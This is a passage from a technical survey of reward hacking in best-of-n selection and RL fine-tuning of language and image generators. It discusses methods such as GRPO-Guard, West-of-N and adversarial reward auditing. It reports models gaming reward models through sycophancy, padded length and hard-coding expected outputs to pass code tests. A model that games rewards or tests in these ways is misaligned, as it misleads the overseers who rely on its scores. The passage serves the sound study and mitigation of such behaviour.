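A penalty for moving away from the previous generator never stops the equivalent n from growing. A penalty for moving away from the base policy stops it only if $wn<1$, so with best-of-4 the base policy's weight, $1-w$, must be more than three quarters. When this condition holds, the equivalent n settles at $(1-w)/(1-wn)$, which is 4 in the last row.

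J-BOND's penalty pulls the generator toward the moving anchor, so it should slow the generator's drift from the base policy without stopping it. In the experiments, a stronger penalty did slow the drift, and the KL divergence rose linearly during training. This is expected, because the divergence is roughly $\log N-1$ and each round multiplies N by a constant. Sessa and colleagues count it as an advantage that engineers needn't choose a fixed penalty strength. But the divergence keeps rising, so someone has to decide when to stop training to limit reward hacking.

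### The measured error goes out of date

The guarantees by Huang and colleagues and by Sriraman and Block depend on the reward model's error on the base policy's answers. After a round of training, the candidates come from the trained generator instead, and the reward model's error on those may differ.

In the Sydney example, the reward model had a mean squared error of 0.2 on ordinary answers and ordered 98% of random pairs correctly. Overrated answers made up 1% of the generator's output. After three ideal rounds of best-of-4, they make up 47%, and the mean squared error on the generator's answers is 7.6. About half of random pairs now contain one overrated and one ordinary answer. The reward model puts every such pair in the wrong order, so its accuracy has fallen to about 50%, even though its weights have not changed.

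The ceiling on amplification still applies, so k ideal rounds can multiply the original error by at most $n^k$. After three rounds, this bound allows an error of up to 12.8, which makes it too loose to be useful. Gradient-based training has no such ceiling.

An engineer can get a current figure by labelling answers from the current generator. In this example, 50 such answers would contain about 24 overrated ones, while 50 answers from the base policy would probably contain none.

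### Smart-GRPO: choosing the noise used in training

Engineers often train image generators by reinforcement learning. A common method is *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. The program generates a group of G pictures for a prompt and gives picture $i$ the advantage

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},$$

where $R_i$ is its score. Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one exploit outscores 23 equally good pictures, its advantage is $\sqrt{23}$, or 4.8, whatever its lead, and each of the others gets −0.21.

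A version for flow models, called Flow-GRPO, adds noise at each denoising step to produce varied pictures. Yu, Cui and Liu (2025), in *Smart-GRPO*, argue that most random noise leads to low-scoring pictures and wastes training. Their program searches for better noise at a given step:

1. Start with a normal distribution over noise arrays, with mean $\mu=0$ and standard deviation $\sigma=1$ for every entry.
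2. Draw K noise arrays from it and add each one, suitably scaled, to a copy of the unfinished picture.
3. Make a one-step preview of each finished picture, $x_0\approx z-t\,v_\theta(z,t)$, where $z$ is the noisy copy, $t$ is the noise level and $v_\theta$ is the generator's estimated velocity.
4. Score the previews with the reward model and keep the top fraction.
5. Set $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to the mean and standard deviation of the noise arrays kept.
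6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several times, then use $\mu$, or a draw from the final distribution, as the noise for GRPO training.

The reward model first selects the noise and then scores the resulting pictures for training. The selection relies on previews, which are close to random at high noise levels, so some noise arrays are selected only because the reward model scores their blurred previews too highly.

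Yu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 2,700 prompts, using ImageReward in one experiment and the Aesthetic score in another. Smart-GRPO had the highest average scores in their final comparison, 0.858 for ImageReward and 6.24 for Aesthetic, compared with 0.824 and 6.11 for the next best generator. These differences are small, and the paper gives no margin of error. It also gives the number of evaluation prompts as 300 in one place and 1,000 in another.

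Three further experiments examined the search itself:

- Five iterations of five arrays did slightly better than a single batch of 25 from which the program averaged the best 12.
- When the program kept arrays at random instead of by score, training became unstable and the pictures often degraded.
- With one iteration, the training scores fluctuated. Three iterations made them much steadier, and five gave the best result.

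Averaging might explain part of the gain. The mean of 12 independent noise arrays has a standard deviation of about 0.29 instead of 1, so the program adds much less noise than Flow-GRPO does. Averaging can't explain all of the gain, because the random version also averages its arrays and did badly.

The method brought no statistically significant gain with two other rewards, PickScore and CLIPScore. Yu and colleagues suspect that these models judge noisy pictures poorly. If so, the benefit depends on how well a reward model judges noisy pictures, which its accuracy on finished pictures doesn't measure.

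The bigger problem is that ImageReward and the Aesthetic score were used both for training and for the final evaluation, so the higher scores could come from better pictures or from reward hacking. Telling these apart would require human ratings or a reward model not used in training.

### Groups that share a starting seed

Two related methods use seeds to make comparisons fairer instead of looking for high-scoring noise. In DanceGRPO, all the pictures in a group start from the same seed and differ only because of noise added later.

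This changes which errors the generator learns from. Suppose, as before, that the reward model overrates saturated colour. If all the pictures in a group share a seed that leads to saturated colours, subtracting the group's mean removes the extra score and training doesn't reinforce the saturation. If each picture has its own seed, the saturated one gains an advantage. Even with a shared seed, training still reinforces an exploit that arises from the later noise, because the picture with the exploit outscores the rest of its group.

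*TempFlow-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of variation. For each prompt, it starts from four seeds and makes six branches from each. Each branch follows the deterministic path, receives fresh noise at one chosen step and then continues deterministically, so any difference in score between branches of one seed comes from that noise. The method compares each picture only with others from the same seed.

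They also found that noise in the first few steps changes the score far more than noise near the end, and they give the early steps more weight in training. With 24 pictures per prompt, more seeds helped early in training, while more branches per seed gave better results later.

On GenEval, which tests the number, colour and position of objects, their method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 0.63 to 0.97 in 3,800 training steps. Flow-GRPO reached 0.88 in the same number of steps. After 1,200 steps, the new weighting had added about 10 percentage points and the seed groups about 2. GenEval was again both the training reward and the evaluation metric, so the results show faster optimisation but not how training affected other aspects of the images.

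### When the training reward rises and picture quality falls

*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with separate scores. The researchers trained generators with GenEval, PickScore or a test of legible text as the reward. They judged picture quality by the average score from three learned preference models, scaled so that the untrained generator gets 1. The table compares ordinary training with their method, which reached almost the same training rewards.

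| Generator | Training reward | Its change under ordinary training | Quality, ordinary training | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.63 to 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Legible text | 0.58 to 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 21.5 to 23.1 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | 0.63 to 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
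| FLUX.1-dev | Legible text | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

Ordinary training means Flow-GRPO for Stable Diffusion and DanceGRPO for FLUX. Image quality fell in all four experiments that trained on GenEval or legible text. As training on legible text continued, the words filled more of the picture and the scenes lost detail and variety.

In the PickScore experiment, the separate scores rose, but Wang and colleagues still saw reward hacking in the pictures. Different seeds produced nearly identical faces, and bodies had distorted proportions. The three quality models were also trained on human preferences, so they may share PickScore's errors, and they score one picture at a time, so they cannot detect a loss of variety.

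Wang and colleagues blame a failure of *clipping*, a safeguard in GRPO. Training computes the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each sampled denoising step. Clipping stops a well-scored sample from having any further influence once its ratio exceeds a limit slightly above 1. The logarithm of the ratio is

$$\log r=-\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,dt}-\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{\sigma_t\sqrt{dt}},$$

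where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the old and new predictions for the step, $\epsilon$ is the random noise, and $\sigma_t\sqrt{dt}$ is the size of that noise. The first term is always negative. If $d=\|\Delta\mu\|/(\sigma_t\sqrt{dt})$, a random sample has a ratio above 1 with probability $\Phi(-d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This is 48% for $d=0.1$ but only 2% for $d=4$. Since a picture consists of a great many numbers, tiny changes to each can add up to a large $d$. In their measurements of Flow-GRPO, no sample ever reached the upper limit.

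GRPO-Guard removes the negative term, rescales the logarithm so that one limit works for every step, and evens out the steps' influence. Human evaluators compared 100 pairs of images and clearly preferred its results to those of ordinary training, for image quality and overall.

The comparison is weaker because Wang and colleagues' baseline omits the KL penalty that the original Flow-GRPO includes to limit reward hacking. GRPO-Guard also didn't restore Stable Diffusion's quality, which stayed at 0.89 after training on GenEval. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping cannot correct flaws in the reward.

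They also tested the weighting from TempFlow-GRPO on legible text. It raised the training reward much faster, but quality started to fall much earlier. The test left out the branches and seed groups, so it doesn't evaluate the whole method. But it shows that reaching a given training reward in fewer steps can just mean reaching the hacking threshold sooner.

### Filtering the training samples

Another approach is to remove suspicious samples before the generator learns from them. *GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models. For each pair of *rollouts* (samples drawn during training) for the same prompt, it subtracts the generator's internal activations for the lower-scoring answer from those for the higher-scoring one. The result is a direction that represents improvement according to the reward model.

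A small network simplifies these directions, and the program averages them over the whole batch, giving more weight to pairs with a larger difference in score. It then flags the few rollouts whose directions differ most from the average. Half the time, it replaces a flagged rollout with the highest-scoring unflagged rollout for the same prompt. Otherwise, it picks one of the remaining unflagged rollouts for that prompt at random.

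GRPO keeps low-scoring answers in the training data, whereas best-of-n distillation by simple imitation uses only the winners. The generator learns from the low-scoring answers what to avoid, and including them keeps the group's mean score from drifting towards the scores of a few exploits.

Zhou and colleagues tested the filter on dialogue with a learned reward model and on mathematics with checked answers, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They report that training was steadier and final performance was better with the filter than with four earlier methods, including when they deliberately corrupted some of the rewards.

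The filter should work best while an exploit is rare. A few courteous answers about Sydney would probably stand out from the batch's average direction. After three ideal rounds of best-of-4, they make up 47% of the answers, and their high scores give them extra weight in the average. The average is then likely to point towards the exploit, so the filter would start to flag the sound answers instead.

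## Retraining the reward model on selected samples

Filtering samples leaves the reward model's errors in place, but engineers can try to correct them by retraining the reward model. Whether retraining removes an exploit or reinforces it depends largely on who labels the new data.

### What annotators see in selected samples

The exploit discussed earlier has a base probability of 0.001 and outscores everything else. Annotators who label 1,000 ordinary samples will see it about once on average, and there is a 37% chance that they won't see it at all. If they instead label the winners of 1,000 best-of-100 runs, they will see it about 95 times, because best-of-100 returns it 9.5% of the time. The program has to draw and score 100,000 candidates, but the annotators still label only 1,000.

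Corrections of this kind also have a large effect on training. In the Bradley–Terry loss, the gradient of a comparison with respect to the scores is proportional to $1-\sigma(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l))$, the probability that the reward model assigned to the answer the annotator rejected. This probability is 0.65 if an annotator prefers the plain Canberra answer to the courteous Sydney one, but only 0.02 for a pair that the reward model already orders correctly by 4 points.

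A rarer exploit, with a base probability of one in 100,000, would appear about once among the 1,000 winners, so annotators could easily miss it. But best-of-100 would also show it to only about one user in a thousand. Labelling winners therefore finds the exploits users are most likely to see, as long as n and the generator stay the same.

One round of retraining may not be enough, because one exploit can hide another. Suppose answers naming Sydney fill the top 1% of scores, and answers with an invented source fill the next 0.1%. Best-of-500 returns a Sydney answer 99% of the time and an answer with an invented source only 0.3% of the time. Once retraining has lowered the scores of the Sydney answers, answers with an invented source score highest, and best-of-500 returns one 39% of the time.

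This assumes that annotators recognise the exploit. Most would notice that Sydney is not the capital, but fewer would check a source. If they approve the exploit too, labelling more selected samples only adds training data that favours it.

### Labels made by the reward model

Human labels are expensive, so Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, let a preference model label new data for its successor. The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N". Their method has four steps:

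1. Train a preference model on human comparisons.
2. Draw N answers to each new prompt from the generator.
3. Use the preference model to find the best and the worst of the N, and record the best as preferred.
4. Train a new reward model on the human comparisons and the recorded pairs together.

Choosing the two extremes removes most random labelling errors. If quality and error are independent standard normals, a reward model orders only 75% of random pairs correctly, but it orders the best and worst of 64 correctly about 99.9% of the time. Choosing extremes does not remove the errors caused by an exploit. The exploit with base probability 0.001 appears in 0.2% of random pairs, but the preference model would rank it best of 64 in 6.2% of prompts, and all of those labels would be wrong. Annotators labelling the same pairs would have had many chances to correct the error, but the preference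 model's labels reinforce it in the new reward model.

Pace and colleagues prove a result that seems to rule this out. If the model's predicted preference probability is within $\epsilon$ of the true one for every pair of answers, then as N grows, the chance that the label is correct approaches at least $1-2\epsilon$. One $\epsilon$ is there because the model may overestimate how clearly the selected pair differs, and the other because it may underestimate the clearest true difference. The proof also assumes that some pair has a practically certain preference.

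This condition is strong because it must hold for every pair. In the Australian example, the reward model gives the Sydney answer a 65% chance of beating the plain Canberra answer, when the true figure is 3%. That pair alone makes $\epsilon$ at least 0.62, so the guarantee is only that a probability is above −0.24, which is true of any probability.

The method worked well in the experiments. The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts, with generators and reward models of 11 billion parameters each. The win rate is how often a separate preference model, trained on held-out human comparisons, picked the best-of-64 summary over an ordinary one.

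| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy on human comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human comparisons | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus model-labelled random pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best-of-64 against a random answer | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best-of-64 against worst-of-64 | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The gain from West-of-N was similar to or greater than the gain from adding the same amount of human data. Pace and colleagues suggest that this is because the human comparisons contain answers that their generator would rarely produce, while the new pairs come from the generator itself. In the third row, accuracy on human comparisons fell while best-of-n improved. When Pace and colleagues repeated the procedure with answers from the newly trained generator, the accuracy gains shrank, but the reward model chose better summaries.

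They looked for reward hacking as N rose to 64 and found none. That is good evidence that the method does not amplify common errors, but the test could easily miss a rare one. An exploit with a base probability of one in 10,000 would appear in 0.6% of best-of-64 outputs, so it could lower the win rate by at most 0.6 percentage points.

Two optional filters might affect exploits in opposite ways. Keeping only the pairs the preference model is most confident about would tend to keep exploits, because they score so high. Removing pairs that the generator was unlikely to produce could remove some rare exploits. Both filters improved the results. The likelihood filter improved accuracy less than the confidence filter did, but gave better best-of-n outputs.

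### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the loop with fresh labels from outside. Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton, they used a gold model in place of human annotators. It had 7 billion parameters, the generator had 410 million, and the proxy reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for simulating human feedback. Each of the four rounds had the same steps:

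1. The latest generator writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model chooses the better answer in each pair.
3. A new proxy reward model trains on the comparisons.
4. The generator trains against the proxy for 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with a very weak KL penalty.

This loop trains the generator instead of using best-of-n, but the effect is similar. By the second round, the generator already tends to produce outputs that the previous proxy overrated, so even a random pair of its answers is likely to include some.

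The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences when the generator had restarted from the base policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. A little over-optimisation remained after the fourth, whatever the researchers carried over from earlier rounds.

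They compared several ways of carrying things over.

| Design choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only; all rounds; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Using all rounds was best |
| Reward function | Latest proxy; mean or minimum of all proxies; one proxy with averaged weights | Little difference with small proxies; the mean and minimum improved markedly with larger ones |
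| Starting generator | Base policy; latest generator; a point between the latest generator and its own starting point | The base policy was most robust |

A proxy trained on only the latest round's 1,000 comparisons avoided the collapse seen in the first round, which also used 1,000. So it matters which answers get labels. The number of comparisons matters too. By the fourth round, a proxy trained on all 4,000 comparisons collected so far clearly beat one trained on a sample of 1,000 from all the rounds, which did only slightly better than one trained on the latest 1,000.

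The arithmetic of selection helps explain why restarting from the base policy is robust. Five ideal rounds of best-of-4 raise the exploit's probability from 0.1% under the base policy to 64%. If the retrained reward model then ranks the exploit last, restarting returns its probability to 0.1% immediately. If the engineers keep the trained generator instead, best-of-4 selects the exploit only when all four candidates are exploits, so its probability falls to 17% after one more round and to 0.1% after two.

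Recovery is much slower if the generator has almost stopped producing sound answers. If 99.9% of its outputs are exploits at the start, 77% still are after four rounds of best-of-4 with the corrected reward model, and 36% are after five.

Wolf and colleagues saw something similar. When they continued from the latest generator, its outputs had become less varied, and the average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from an intermediate point gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting removes the exploits but also discards useful training. Wolf and colleagues expect the intermediate option to become more competitive with larger reward models, as it did when they moved from 70 million to 160 million parameters.

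The simulated annotator is also a limitation. The gold model supplies the labels and evaluates the results, so the experiment shows that repeated rounds help a proxy learn the gold model's preferences. The experiment could not detect an exploit that also scores well under the gold model.

### Updating the reward model at every step

When the reward model is retrained only between rounds, the generator has thousands of steps to exploit a fixed reward model. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates both networks at every step. The task is mathematics with known reference answers, and the reward model takes the question, the reference answer and the generator's solution as input. At each step, the generator trains with GRPO on groups of 16 solutions, and then the reward model trains on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution.

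The correct solution in each pair is written by the generator and accepted by Math-Verify, a rule-based program. In a test on labelled solutions, 345 of the 360 that Math-Verify accepted were correct, but so were 204 of the 738 it rejected, because it often fails to find an answer in an unusual format. Hong and colleagues therefore do not use rejected solutions as the incorrect examples. Instead, a second language model rewrites the correct solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and Math-Verify confirms that the answer is wrong.

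The table gives the average accuracy over five mathematics tests. For Qwen with the fixed reward model, it lists 29.2, the mean of the five published scores, because the paper's printed average of 38.9 does not match those scores.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
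| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the fixed reward model, the generator's accuracy collapsed at around step 120, just as the training reward jumped to nearly 1. Cooper's training reward stayed near 0.5. On a standard test with a fixed set of solutions, however, the fixed reward model was 89.4% accurate and Cooper's stayed at about 89.7% throughout training. Accuracy on such a test therefore couldn't be used to tell which reward model the generator could exploit.

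It is less clear how Cooper prevents the exploitation. Hong and colleagues attribute it to the reward model adapting as the generator changes. But the incorrect examples are correct solutions rewritten to be wrong, so the reward model never trains directly on the exploits the generator has found. Their ablation, which replaced continuous scores with yes-or-no ones, doesn't show whether this explanation is right. The practical gain is also modest, because Cooper needs a reliable checker, and training on the checker alone comes within about half a percentage point of Cooper's result.

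### An adversary that searches for exploits

A separate network can search for exploits in advance, whereas annotators and checkers find them only after a generator has produced them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a language model called the Hacker to get high scores from a frozen reward model. A second network, the Auditor, learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from sound answers by reading the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker's objective also penalizes detection, so the two networks train against each other.

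Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good, so the method estimates which ones are suspicious. Each prompt in the dataset has a preferred and a rejected answer, and the method compares directions in activation space, starting from the rejected answer. An answer counts as suspicious if it scores well above the preferred answer but lies in a different direction from the one leading to the preferred answer.

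Once the Auditor is ready, the researchers freeze it and train a fresh generator on the reward

$$\hat r(x,y)\cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma},$$

where $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is sound and $\gamma$ sets the severity. If $\gamma=2$, an answer with a score of 3 and an $A$ of 0.2 gets a reward of only 0.12.

The experiments include two comparisons that retrain the reward model, which the method itself does not do. One retrains it on answers that an ensemble disagrees about, and the other on the Hacker's own answers. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing visible code tests by tricks such as hard-coding the expected outputs.

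| Method | Sycophancy | Answer length in tokens | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Retrained on ensemble disagreements | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Retraining on the Hacker's answers removed much of the exploitation but left far more of it than the Auditor did. Beigi and colleagues argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that the generator can eventually get around, while the Auditor checks continuously. But they freeze the Auditor too, so the generator faces a fixed reward function in both cases. The Auditor may instead do better because it trained through many rounds of the contest, or because the activations contain information that a single score loses.

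The combined reward is a new proxy, and selection can exploit its errors too. The Auditor missed about 5% of gaming answers in the reported measurements. If it misses 5% of samples containing the exploit with base probability 0.001, and the missed samples keep the highest scores, best-of-100 returns the exploit 0.5% of the time instead of 9.5%. Best-of-10,000 still returns it 39% of the time.

A detector can also help against exploits it was not trained on. One way to measure this is the chance that it ranks a random sound answer above a random exploit, where 0.5 is guessing. This chance was 0.75 to 0.77 when the detector was trained on sycophancy and tested on excessive length, or the reverse. It was only 0.55 to 0.62 when one of the two domains was gaming. Repairing one exploit may therefore remove similar ones, but there is little reason to expect it to protect against very different ones.

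### Bandits whose rewards change

Bandit theory has a branch for rewards that change over time. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the total change with a *variation budget*. If $\mu_t^k$ is the average reward of arm $k$ in round $t$, they require

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_k\big|\mu_t^k-\mu_{t+1}^k\big|\le V.$$

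The rewards may drift slowly or jump, as long as the total change stays within $V$. *Regret* is the average reward lost over $T$ rounds compared with always playing the best arm at the time. With $K$ arms, the lowest regret any algorithm can guarantee is of order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to a factor that depends on $\log K$.

The formula comes from a worst case in which the $T$ rounds are divided into batches of length $\Delta$, and in each batch one random arm is better than the rest by $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{K/\Delta}$, no algorithm can reliably find the good arm before the batch ends, so the total loss is about $\varepsilon T$. The changes between batches add up to about $\varepsilon T/\Delta$, which must not exceed the budget $V$. Choosing the shortest batches that the budget allows gives the formula.

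With four arms and a budget of 1, the loss per round is about 7% of the maximum reward over 10,000 rounds and 1.6% over a million, ignoring constants. If the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the loss per round does not shrink.

An algorithm in this setting has to decide how much to rely on old observations, which reduce random error but may reflect rewards that no longer apply. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, show that upper-confidence-bound algorithms achieve the best possible order of regret if they restart periodically, use only a recent window of observations, or give older observations less weight.

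In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, forgetting old comparisons made the results worse because their gold model never changed. A comparison from the first round was still correct in the fourth, even though the generator's outputs and the proxy's scores had changed. Forgetting would make more sense if the annotators' preferences shifted.

The guarantees also do not transfer because they assume that the algorithm observes true rewards and that the sequence of average rewards is fixed in advance. Besbes and colleagues let the average rewards change in any way within the budget, but not in response to the algorithm's choices. When engineers retrain a reward model on selected samples, the selection determines which errors the annotators see, and therefore how the scores change.

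Ordinary regret then overlooks how returning an answer can change what later answers are worth. For example, a program can return either its top-scoring answer or a cautious standard answer, which is always worth 0.6. The top-scoring answer is an exploit worth 0 until ten users have received it. The annotators then notice, the engineers retrain the reward model, and the top-scoring answer is worth 1 from then on. A program that gives the standard answer 1,000 times earns 600 and has zero regret, because the top-scoring answer was worth 0 each time. Always returning the top-scoring answer would have earned 990.

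*Policy regret* measures this difference by comparing the reward the program earned with what another sequence of choices would have earned, including the changes those choices would have caused. Here it is 390. No algorithm can keep policy regret low in every case. If the first choice permanently determines all later rewards, and nothing indicates which choice is good, even the best algorithm will be wrong half the time. Self-labelled data can create a situation like this, because an exploit that is selected early enters the training data as a good example.

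Wolf and colleagues point to a closer match, the theory of *performative prediction*, in which a model's predictions change the data it is later applied to. They call a reward model performatively stable if retraining it on the outputs that result from using it leaves it unchanged. Repeated retraining converges to such a point under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the outputs. They note that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition. Best-of-n can break it too, since a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can change which sample is selected.

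A stable ranking after retraining is reassuring only if the labels come from a source other than the reward model. If the model labels its own data, the labels will always match its scores, so retraining on them provides no signal to change the ranking, however many of the top-ranked samples are exploits.

### Why old scores and thresholds expire

The average proxy reward of a generator's answers can rise after engineers retrain the reward model, even if the answers are no better. The training data determine only the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues note, so retraining can shift every score by the same amount. If the average goes from 2.6 to 3.1, for example, every score may have risen by 0.5.

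Retraining can also change the size of the score differences. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a unanimous preference looks like a 75% preference, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.1. Cleaner labels in the next round would make the differences larger, and so would labels from the reward model itself, because they always agree with its scores.

Wolf and colleagues therefore rescale each reward model's scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then measure the distance between the two models' score distributions. This can reveal a difference among the highest scores that the averages hide, but it does not check whether the two models give high scores to the same answers. If the scores are symmetrical around zero, flipping their signs reverses the ranking without changing the distribution.

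Retraining affects the settings of selection methods in different ways.

| Setting | If every score rises by a constant | If the scale stretches | If different outputs reach the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| n in best-of-n | Still valid | Still valid | Out of date |
| $\lambda$ in soft best-of-n | Still valid | Out of date | Out of date |
| $\beta$ in InferenceTimePessimism | Still valid | Out of date | Out of date |
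| Score threshold in rewind-and-repeat | Out of date | Out of date | Out of date |

Adding a constant to every score can also change how the Auditor's formula ranks answers. With $\gamma=2$, a sound answer with a score of 2 and an $A$ of 0.9 gets 1.62, well above the exploit's 0.12. If every score were 5 lower, the sound answer would get −2.43 and the exploit −0.08, so the exploit would rank higher. The formula therefore needs positive scores. Retraining the reward model would also change the activations that the Auditor reads, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit the method.

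Of the settings, n stays valid longest, but it too depends on which outputs score highest. In the earlier example, where true reward equals the score percentile except in a faulty top fraction $p$, the best n is roughly $1/\sqrt p$. If repairing the reward model cuts $p$ from 0.1% to 0.001%, the best n rises from 31 to about 316. Training the generator with one ideal round of best-of-4 instead lowers the best n from 31 to about 8.

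Setting n too high loses more true reward than setting it too low. An engineer who keeps n at 31 after the repair gets an average true reward of 0.97 instead of 0.99. But if the engineer has tuned n to 316 and the next retraining introduces a new fault in the top 0.1%, true reward falls to 0.73, when n = 31 would have given 0.94. It is therefore safer to return to a small n after each retraining and raise it only once new measurements support a larger value.

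Those measurements may not require many new labels. If the generator is unchanged, an engineer can use the retrained reward model to rescore outputs that already have true scores, work out their new percentiles and run HedgeTune again. This requires outputs that were not used in the retraining, because the reward model will look more accurate than it is on outputs whose labels it has learned. If the generator has also changed, the old outputs no longer represent the candidates, and the engineer needs true scores for new outputs.
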